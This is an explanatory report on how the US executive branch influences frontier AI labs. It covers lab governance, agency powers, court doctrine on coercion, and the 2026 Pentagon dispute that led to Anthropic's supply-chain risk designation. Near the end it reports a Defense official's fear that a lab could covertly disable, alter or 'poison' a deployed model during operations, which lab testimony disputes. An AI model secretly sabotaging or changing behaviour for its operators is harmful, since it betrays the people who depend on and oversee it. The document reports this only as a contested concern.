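# Political influence of the US executive over frontier AI development and the governance of leading labs

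## The labs, the executive branch and the powers that connect them

The US executive branch consists of the President, the White House offices, and the departments and agencies that answer to the President. Its influence over frontier AI is its ability to steer the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These models are called frontier models, and the companies are called frontier labs. The leading American labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

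Much of the executive branch's influence over AI labs requires no new law. An agency can buy a lab's models or refuse to, and it can require a licence before a model is exported. An official can also call a lab's chief executive and ask for a launch to be delayed, and the lab may agree even though no law requires it to. Outsiders can't easily tell who prompted a release decision. To work out who could have made such a request, and who could have refused it, they need to know how the labs govern themselves and what powers each part of the government holds.

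### Who decides inside a lab

Anthropic's account of its own governance describes the standard corporate arrangement, in which directors choose and supervise the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. Shareholders usually elect the directors. The chief executive therefore normally signs defence contracts and takes calls from the Commerce Secretary, and the board matters mainly because it can support or replace the chief executive.

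Founders hold the deciding votes on most questions of control at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes through special shares. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta in the same way. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls and which went public in June 2026. Outside shareholders can object when these companies make or refuse a concession to the government, but they cannot outvote the founders.

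OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a legal form in which directors must weigh more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, lists what the company's board must balance: the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But under Delaware law, only stockholders with enough shares can sue to enforce that balance, not users or concerned citizens. The duty also leaves directors wide discretion, since a board could plausibly defend either signing or refusing a military contract as the choice that serves humanity.

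**OpenAI.** OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In a reorganisation in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time. It does this through special voting rights, because it holds only a minority stake. When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26%, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the value of the Foundation's holding at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including about $27 billion in rights to further shares.

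The Foundation can also veto new model releases under OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The attorneys general are state officials and do not answer to the President. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across the whole organisation. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but is only an observer on the Group's board.

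The weak point is that the supervising board and the board it supervises have largely the same members. In January 2026 the Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026) reported that the two boards shared all but one member. OpenAI had promised that a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board within a year of the reorganisation. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported that David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined in July. In September the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had earlier led safety work at the government's AI testing institute, joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked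 outsiders to judge every developer by behaviour they can verify.

OpenAI remains a private company. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion, but said it had not decided when to list (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

**Anthropic.** Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, the largest ever according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The buyers got very little control, because most of the power lies with two shares that have no claim on profits.

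One belongs to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised Anthropic on the design, describe a group of experts whose power grows until they elect a majority of the board. As of late October, the trust has five seats and four trustees: Neil Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs it; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

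The other share belongs to a company that the seven co-founders own together. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the share's votes follow the split among public shareholders if most of the founders cannot agree, and that the share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

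The board was less independent than its design suggests for at least part of 2026. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and when the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority. Then one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, found the seat still empty on 7 October. That left three trust appointees and three other directors, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break ties. The trust's founding agreement was also unpublished at that date, so outsiders could not check how shareholders might dissolve it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the later share filing that the founders and employees, voting together, can overrule the trust. On that reading, the trust constrains the chief executive,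 but its decisions are not final while the founders stay.

The big technology companies that finance these two labs do not formally control them. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, describes their stakes as hedges on their own AI work and suspects they stay below a controlling size to avoid attention from regulators. Amazon and Google's Anthropic shares generally carry no votes, but both companies, like Microsoft, also have influence because they supply the labs with computing power. All three sell to the federal government, which gives officials a second way to reach a lab that refuses to deal with them directly.

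**Safety frameworks.** Each lab has also published rules on when a model is safe enough to release, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The basic method is the same. The lab names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it and tests each new model against that threshold. If a model crosses it, the lab must have specified safeguards in place before release. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal group of experts reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

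A lab writes its own framework and can rewrite it. A California law that took effect in January 2026 limits this somewhat by requiring the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it, and explain material changes. Frameworks also help researchers study political influence, because they provide a date or a condition to compare with what the lab did. If a launch comes much later than the lab's own tests would require, the delay needs another explanation.

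### The parts of the executive and what the law lets them do

White House offices have little direct legal power over companies. The National Security Council coordinates defence and intelligence policy, the Office of Science and Technology Policy advises on research and technology, and the Office of Management and Budget instructs agencies on how to buy AI. All of them work through the departments, whose heads the President can dismiss, so a phone call from the President's staff tends to have more influence than their formal authority suggests.

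**Buying and excluding.** The Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, is an important customer. Like other buyers, it can propose terms that a lab can refuse, but it can also formally declare a supplier a danger to government systems. This declaration, called a supply-chain risk designation, bars the supplier's products from the systems it covers. Congress has provided two such powers, one for the department's own national security systems and one that other agencies can use too. The department used both against Anthropic in 2026, and courts have disagreed about the results (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

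**Export licensing.** The Commerce Department decides which sensitive goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country. Of the powers described here, this one combines speed, secrecy and legal force most fully. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, which matters to labs with many foreign employees. Commerce can write a general rule or send an is-informed letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a given export. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the statute that companies ordinarily use to challenge agencies in court.

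**Testing.** Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI tests frontier models for national security risks. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. Testers can examine models before and after release, and developers may provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The agreements are voluntary. They give CAISI valuable early access to models but do not serve as licences to release them.

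**Intelligence.** The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, and the Central Intelligence Agency also buy AI systems. Their particular advantage is access to classified information. When an official warns that a foreign intelligence service could misuse a model, the lab may have nobody with the clearance to read the evidence, and a judge will usually give the government's assessment considerable weight.

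**Emergency powers.** Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the President can require companies to accept government orders and fill them ahead of others when national defence calls for it. Congress wrote the Act with steel and munitions in mind, and it is far from clear that the President could use it to make a lab retrain a model or drop its rules on what its models may be used for. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President restrict many transactions with foreign parties after declaring an emergency.

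**Investigation.** The Justice Department enforces competition law. The Federal Trade Commission can order a company to hand over information without first accusing it of anything. The Securities and Exchange Commission reviews the registration filings of a company that wants to sell shares, and the sale ordinarily cannot begin until the registration takes effect. Delay alone would hurt a lab that needs tens of billions of dollars. Congress made both commissions partly independent of the President, but that independence has shrunk. In February 2025 the President ordered independent agencies to submit important rules for White House review, and in March he dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's two Democratic members.

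**Spending.** Congress appropriates federal money, but executive officials often choose who receives grants, loans and research contracts. They also often choose who can lease federal land for data centres.

### Statute, regulation, executive order, request

Suppose officials want a lab to hold back a new model for thirty days. They could ask Congress to require it by law. Both chambers would have to pass the bill, normally by public vote, and the President would sign it. The law would then bind every company it covers. This could take years, and Congress might refuse.

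An agency could instead write a regulation, a binding rule made under a power Congress has already granted. The agency normally publishes a draft, takes comments and gives reasons, though military and foreign affairs matters are exempt from much of this procedure. A company can sue if the rule exceeds the statute or the agency's reasoning is arbitrary.

An executive order, a written instruction from the President to federal agencies, is quicker, but by itself it creates no new duty for a private company. In the leading case, from 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by order without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. So without a statute, a President who wants the thirty days can tell agencies to ask for them, or to favour suppliers who agree, but cannot impose them by order alone.

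The executive's remaining option is to ask a lab to do something, which requires no statute or draft and may leave no document behind. The lab is free to refuse, and if it complies, there is usually no decision for anyone to appeal.

The government has good reasons to make requests of labs instead of writing rules. A dangerous capability may need attention in the week a model is finished, long before any rule could be ready. Officials may know of a threat they cannot describe in public. Unlike a rule, a request leaves the company free to refuse. It also gives a say to an elected administration rather than only to unelected lab founders, though this argument depends on voters finding out about the request.

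Some requests are less voluntary than they look. The Commerce Secretary who asks for a delay also oversees export licences, and the defence official who dislikes a contract clause can start the process of excluding a lab. A chief executive can have these powers in mind even if the official doesn't mention them. Lawyers call it jawboning when the government informally pushes a private party to do something it has not ordered by law.

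### Main dates in 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Department directive on any-lawful-use contract terms |
| 3 March | Supply-chain risk designation of Anthropic |
| 2 June | Executive order on AI |
| 12 June | Commerce Department export letter, withdrawn 30 June |
| 26 June to 9 July | Limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
| 27 August | California federal court ruling on the Anthropic designation |
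| 25 September | Washington, D.C., appeals court ruling on the parallel designation |
| 29 September | White House accord with AI companies |
| 15 October | Task-force charter |

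## How to tell policy from political pressure

Voters elect a President partly to stand up to powerful industries, and a President who never tried to change what AI companies do would be neglecting the job. The fact that an official changed a lab's plans therefore does little to show whether the official was making policy or applying political pressure. The distinction depends on the official's means and purpose.

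Political influence is the use of public office, including its powers, money and access, to change a company's decision when no general rule requires the change. Ordinary regulation binds every company in the same position. For example, if the Commerce Department required all labs to report the theft of a model, a lab could read the rule and know what it had to do, whoever was President.

The government can also get its way as a large customer without misusing public office. The Defense Department can insist on a feature and refuse to buy if a lab won't build it, as an airline might with an aircraft maker. This becomes political influence once officials use powers unrelated to the purchase, for example by delaying a lab's export licence to win a contract dispute. Persuasion relies on argument alone, and the lab loses nothing by rejecting it. In regulatory capture, companies steer the regulator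 that should be overseeing them. Capture and pressure can occur together, since a lab with friends in the White House could get officials to put pressure on its competitor.

Much political influence is proper, and critics of "political pressure" usually mean the improper kind. An official who calls a lab because its model is helping someone attack a hospital network is using public office to change a decision, but hardly anyone would object. Explaining what makes other calls objectionable is harder. Courts have worked on this question for sixty years, mostly in cases about speech.

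### Where persuasion becomes coercion

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963) arose from the work of the Rhode Island Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone. It sent distributors notices on official stationery, listing publications it found objectionable and thanking them in advance for their cooperation. The notices usually added that the commission had a duty to recommend prosecutions, and local police got copies of the lists. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 notices. It stopped filling orders for the listed titles and collected unsold copies from shops, and a police officer usually visited to ask what it had done in response. The state's attorney general later conceded that several of the books were not legally obscene.

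Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice. The Court agreed that Silverstein would have broken no law by ignoring it, but ruled against the state because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" to prosecute them. Officials could still consult a distributor privately if they genuinely meant to help it obey the law. Justice Harlan, the only dissenter, thought that a distributor who disagreed with the commission could go to court. But the majority noted that a distributor loses little by dropping a few titles and so has little reason to sue. The publishers, who had more at stake, brought the case.

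*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned a regulator with much more power, Maria Vullo, who ran the New York department that oversees insurers and other financial companies. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, accused her of using what the ABA Journal calls "pressure tactics" to make banks and insurers cut ties with it. According to the NRA, she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would go easier on violations of insurance law if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this conduct, if it happened, violated the First Amendment. *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024), published in The Regulatory Review, explains that the justices had to assume the NRA's claims were true because a lower court had dismissed the suit before trial.

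Courts have to distinguish attempts to "convince" from attempts to "coerce", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024). In *Vullo* the justices considered the official's tone, her regulatory power over the listener, whether the listener took her words as a threat, and whether she referred to bad consequences. Some of the insurance was illegal and Vullo was entitled to penalise it, but that did not help her case. An official can misuse a valid power by offering not to use it in exchange for something else.

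Although the NRA had won on the principle, the appeals court dismissed its suit again in 2025, according to the reference article *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. The court relied on qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless the law was already clear when they acted.

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that two states and five social media users lacked standing to sue over the Biden administration's contacts with Facebook, Twitter and other platforms, so it did not decide whether those contacts were coercive. White House staff, health officials and the FBI had urged the platforms, sometimes angrily, to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. Standing requires a personal injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had begun doing so before many of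 the contacts, so no plaintiff could tie a particular removal to a particular official. The plaintiffs also could not show that the officials were likely to cause them further harm. The three dissenters thought that one user had standing, and that the officials' conduct was subtler than the conduct in *NRA v. Vullo* but just as coercive. AI users who suspect that a lab quietly gave in to an official would have the same difficulty proving it.

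All three cases concern speech, so they would help a lab more against pressure over its political views than against pressure over a launch date. Officials who ask a lab to hold back a model for security tests may have no interest in suppressing anyone's opinions, and courts have not settled whether releasing a model is a form of speech.

### Conditions and retaliation

The government does not have to give any company a contract, and it can decline for almost any reason, but not because the company exercised a constitutional right. Lawyers call it an unconstitutional condition when the government makes a benefit depend on giving up a right, for example by requiring a company to stay silent when it could not order that silence directly.

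In *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Beryl Howell (2025) relied on several Supreme Court precedents that protect people from government retaliation for their speech or political allegiance. In one, from 1972, a Texas college teacher alleged that his college had dropped him for criticising its governing board. The Court extended the protection to contractors in 1996. One of the 1996 cases involved a towing company that an Illinois city had stopped giving work after its owner refused to support the mayor's re-election.

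The government can still decide what it is buying. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that Congress could choose which HIV programmes to fund, but could not require the groups it funded to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. By the same logic, an agency can specify how a model must answer the agency's staff, but cannot require the lab's chief executive to endorse the administration's AI policy as a condition of the contract.

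Some conditions fall between policy and political pressure, and courts do not always side with the contractor. Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule* reports that a Maryland federal judge declined to block a Trump order requiring contractors to disavow "racially discriminatory DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] activities." The judge found that the challengers had not shown that the order was likely to violate free speech.

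Retaliation is a government penalty for what someone said or refused to agree to. Under the test that Howell applied, a plaintiff has to prove three things:

1. The plaintiff did something that the First Amendment protects.
2. The government responded with an action that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again.
3. The protected activity caused the government's action.

A lab that lost access to federal customers could probably prove deterrence easily, but it would find it harder to prove that it had engaged in protected activity. A chief executive who criticises mass surveillance in public is clearly engaging in speech, but a lab that declines to sign a contract clause may only be making a business decision, and the government can say that a negotiation failed. Anthropic's challenge to its supply-chain designation raises this problem directly.

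Causation is often even harder to prove. Officials rarely write down a bad motive, so plaintiffs rely on timing, public remarks and the treatment of similar companies. Even then, the government can win by proving it would have done the same anyway.

### The orders against law firms

In 2025 President Trump used contracts, security clearances and access to officials against several large law firms. He has much the same tools available against AI labs, and the firms' lawsuits are the closest parallel outside AI.

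The 6 March 2025 order against Perkins Coie directed agencies to suspend the clearances of everyone at the firm, limit its employees' access to federal buildings, and largely stop hiring them. Its most damaging provisions put pressure on the firm's clients. Federal contractors would have to disclose any business with Perkins Coie, and agencies were to terminate contracts on which the firm had worked, as far as the law allowed. Clients began leaving within days. The firm's fifteen largest clients, which supplied almost a quarter of its revenue, all held or competed for federal contracts.

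Perkins Coie had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign and had opposed Trump's side in election lawsuits. The order cited this work, which made causation unusually easy to prove. The firm also submitted about twenty critical statements by Trump, and the government did not dispute that they were authentic. The government's other stated reason for the order was racial discrimination in the firm's hiring. Howell found this a pretext, because the government had cited the firm's public statements about diversity but no evidence of an illegal practice.

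Defending its order against Perkins Coie, the government argued that it was acting as a "contractor and employer" choosing whom to do business with. The argument failed because the government neither employed the firm nor had a contract with it. It would be a serious argument if a lab had refused a term in its own defence contract. Judge Howell struck down the challenged parts of the order in May 2025, and three other firms won similar rulings. In *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Judge John Bates found that the President had picked Jenner because of its causes, its clients and a lawyer it once employed.

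Nine firms settled and promised nearly $1 billion in free legal services, according to Best Law Firms' *Trump Administration Hopes to Revive Executive Orders Targeting Law Firms*. In its ruling for WilmerHale, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described an almost identical order against Paul Weiss, which the President withdrew after that firm made a deal. Howell observed that the published deals seemed only to postpone the threat of an order. No judge ruled on whether the government could have demanded those terms, because the firms that accepted them had no reason to sue.

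The government's best argument concerns security clearances. After the WilmerHale ruling, a White House spokesman said in Blaze News' *Lawfare wins again* that access to the nation's secrets is a judgement for the President and well outside the courts' authority. The Justice Department moved to drop its appeals in March 2026 but then changed its mind, and the appeals court let it continue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*.

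When three appeals judges heard the case in May, one doubted that precedent allowed them to resolve the clearance dispute, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*. The other two pressed the government on how far the President's power over clearances goes, and whether he could deny them to any group he disliked. The district court rulings may therefore not settle the clearance dispute, even if the rest of them stands.

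### Six questions

Courts decide only the cases that someone brings, and a lawful demand can still be an abuse. Six questions help judge a demand, whether or not anyone could sue over it.

1. **Is there legal authority?** A statute should let the official demand this thing for this purpose, and the Constitution should allow it. Anyone may ask a favour, so a missing statute matters most when officials insist.
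2. **Does the demand apply to all alike?** It is harder to misuse a rule for every model above a given capability than an instruction to one company.
3. **Is it public?** Voters can't judge a request they never hear about.
4. **Do officials give reasons?** Others can then check the reasons against the facts, as Howell did with the discrimination claim.
5. **Can an independent body review it?** Courts and Congress qualify. Federal commissions now have a much weaker claim, because the Supreme Court has ruled that Presidents have unlimited authority to fire their members, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*.
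6. **Do officials punish refusal?** A fine for breaking a valid rule is ordinary enforcement. It is a warning sign when officials penalise a lab for refusing something the law does not require, or use an unrelated power to do it.

The answers about authority and punishment matter most, so the answers can't simply be added up into a score. A lab that can safely say no has less need of the other protections. Publicity, reasons and review matter partly because they show whether the lab could refuse.

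### Five invented cases

**A testing rule.** Congress authorises the Commerce Department to test the most capable models for thirty days before release. The department publishes a draft, takes comments and sets a fine for labs that skip the test.

The Defense Department advertises for a model that will answer bomb-disposal teams' questions about explosives. One lab declines to supply it on safety grounds, and the department buys from another.

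The Energy Department offers every lab cheap federal land for data centres. Its published terms forbid executives at labs that accept the land from criticising the administration's energy policy.

An intelligence official tells one lab that a foreign service plans to misuse the lab's next model, and asks for a three-week delay. The evidence is classified, and nobody at the lab has the clearance to see it.

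In a private call weeks before an election, the President asks an AI company's chief executive to delay a voter-information feature that the rival candidate has praised. The President makes no threat, but the company has an export licence pending.

| Case | Authority | Alike for all | Public | Reasons | Independent review | Refusal punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by the set fine |
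| Special model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Land for silence | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classified warning | None needed to ask | No | No | In part | Very little | Unclear |
| President's call | None to insist | No | No | No | No | Unclear |

The testing rule is ordinary policy. A lab that thinks thirty days is too long can say so in the comments, in court or to Congress. The special model is ordinary purchasing, and the lab that declined has lost only the sale. The case would be different if the department then told its other suppliers to stop using that lab's products.

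The land offer shows why counting the answers would mislead. The offer is general, public, explained and open to challenge, but it is still improper because the Energy Department's power to lease land does not allow it to demand executives' silence in return.

The President's call is improper even if no penalty ever follows, because the request serves a candidate's interest in an election, which is not what public office is for. The company's chief executive also has to guess how a refusal would affect the export licence, and cannot easily ask. If the company delays the feature, it can give an engineering reason that outsiders cannot check.

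### Where the test gives no clear answer

The classified warning is the hardest of the five to judge, because most of its bad marks have good reasons. The official approached only one lab because no other lab had the model, and withheld the evidence because publishing it might expose a source. A dishonest official would say the same things on the phone, so the lab can't tell from the call whether the official is honest.

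Courts can only partly help. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* describes how Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers, lost his security clearance under a presidential memorandum in 2025. In December a judge temporarily blocked the decision, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Zaid for representing his clients and denied him a fair process. The judge also accepted that courts may not second-guess predictions about national security. The government has appealed. Under that approach, a lab might get a court to examine why officials singled it out, but the court would be unlikely to decide whether a claimed foreign threat was real.

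Later events can supply some of the missing evidence, though this helps historians more than a chief executive who has to answer the same day. If officials made the same request of the next lab to build a comparable model, the warning looks more sincere. If the delay continued after the threat had passed, or ended the day the lab conceded on an unrelated matter, the warning looks much less sincere.

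A rule written in general terms can also target a single company. For example, officials can write a rule for all models above a certain size when only one company has such a model. The rule may be sensible, because the risk may begin at that size, or it may be a way to target that company without naming it.

Officials can also end court review by withdrawing a demand. Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze* reports that an appeals court lifted a judge's block on the administration's freeze of federal grants because the lawsuit became moot when the White House budget office rescinded its memorandum. A lab that lost three weeks to an order that was later withdrawn might likewise never learn whether the order was lawful.

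The test is least useful when nobody makes a demand. A chief executive who has watched officials punish a competitor may drop a feature before anyone asks. The six questions don't apply then because there is no official act to ask them about, even though the lab has changed its plans.

### Would the test stop the government acting fast?

Officials might object that an attack can unfold in hours, while publishing, explaining and reviewing a decision takes months. If a model were helping someone break into power stations, nobody should wait for a public comment period before acting.

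However, most of the test does not have to be met before the government acts. An official can phone a lab at once and write down the request and the reason the same evening. Publication can wait until the danger has passed. Even in *Bantam Books*, the Supreme Court noted that it had tolerated advance restraints on publishing where judges supervised them and could rule almost immediately. Judges can move quickly. Perkins Coie sued on 11 March 2025, and Judge Howell heard its request for an emergency order the next day.

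The objection has more force when a lab refuses. A government that may not punish refusal has to rely on powers it already holds, such as an export order or a contract term. Sometimes none will apply, and the delay could do real harm. But the 1952 steel-mill ruling already bars a President from compelling the lab without legal authority, so the remedy is for Congress to grant a limited emergency power.

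## Military contract terms and the exclusion of Anthropic

Even without regulatory power, a large customer can get an AI lab to change its usage policy, the rules on what its model may be used for, by refusing to buy otherwise. The Defense Department has more leverage than most customers. It can put the same term in every AI contract, so a lab can't get a better deal from another military office. It buys much of its software through prime contractors, the firms that hold the main contract and bring in other suppliers, and it can require them to pass its terms on to the labs. It also decides which companies may work on its classified systems.

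A supplier also gains power when its customer depends on it. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, complained in May 2026 that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor", meaning Anthropic, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The department could not quickly replace Anthropic's model, Claude, because installing a model on classified systems takes much more work than putting software on a public cloud.

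### The terms in dispute

Most of what the public knows about the negotiations comes from emails and sworn statements described in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department of Defense gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

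Anthropic had relaxed its usage policy for military customers, who could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically on military systems or see what department staff typed into the model, so it had to trust the department to follow them.

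In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a contract term allowing the government any lawful use of the model. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On domestic surveillance, he argued that AI had made things possible that existing law was not written to address.

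An any-lawful-use term matters where the law is permissive, old or unclear, since it does not permit uses that are already illegal. For example, agencies have bought location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine millions of these records into profiles of individuals. Under the clause, government lawyers decide whether that is lawful, often in secret, and the lab has no contractual right to object. The government responds that Congress and the courts should set such limits for everyone, rather than each supplier writing its own.

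On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the demand into general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, they had 180 days to do so. Up to this point the department was acting as an ordinary buyer, because the rule was public and applied to every supplier, and a lab that refused it would lose only the sale.

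### The February ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

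The two threats are hard to reconcile, because officials would be excluding a supplier as a danger to military systems while invoking the Act on the grounds that they could not do without it. Hegseth may have been bargaining, since he wanted Claude on his own terms or not at all. But the law allows a supply-chain designation only when there is a real risk, and Lin later treated the threat to use the Act as evidence that officials did not believe in the risk they described.

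LawAI distinguishes between two things the government might have demanded using its power under the Act to put its own orders first: the existing model without the contractual limits, or a retrained Claude without its safety restrictions.

The government would have had a better case for demanding the existing model without Anthropic's usage restrictions, because the product would have stayed the same. Even so, Commerce Department regulations let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. Retraining would have been harder to compel, because it is unclear whether the Defense Production Act covers products that a company does not already make. Anthropic could also have argued that forced retraining was compelled speech, if courts regard a model's training as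 the developer's speech. Hegseth never invoked the Act, so no court had to decide these questions.

### From the President's post to the designation

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He allowed the Defense Department and similar users six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition.

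Hegseth posted his own order a little over an hour later. He directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. Taken literally, the order would have barred a military shipbuilder from using Claude to draft advertisements. Civilian agencies followed the President's order within days. The Treasury, the regulator of housing finance and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, all cut off Claude.

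Michael wrote the formal justification, a four-page risk memo, on Monday 2 March, one business day after the posts, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. By then OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

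More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that, if the measures lasted, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and challenges under them go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. A company excluded under the newer law must file in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the notice (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

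| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by Congress | 2010 | 2018 |
| Systems covered | The Defense Department's national security systems | Information technology bought by federal agencies |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department |

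The early rulings were already split between Anthropic and the government. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation, the President's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against courts managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. However, they agreed to hear the case quickly.

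### Judge Lin's reasoning

Section 3252 targets adversaries who might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it. Congress was worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code in a global supply chain. In her final ruling, Lin concluded that the law is aimed at "covert acts or hacks", which do not include a company arguing openly about contract terms.

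She then compared the department's fears with the evidence. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic's staff testified that a deployed model does not change, and that the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To change anything, Anthropic must train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone installs it. The government offered no evidence against this account, but argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

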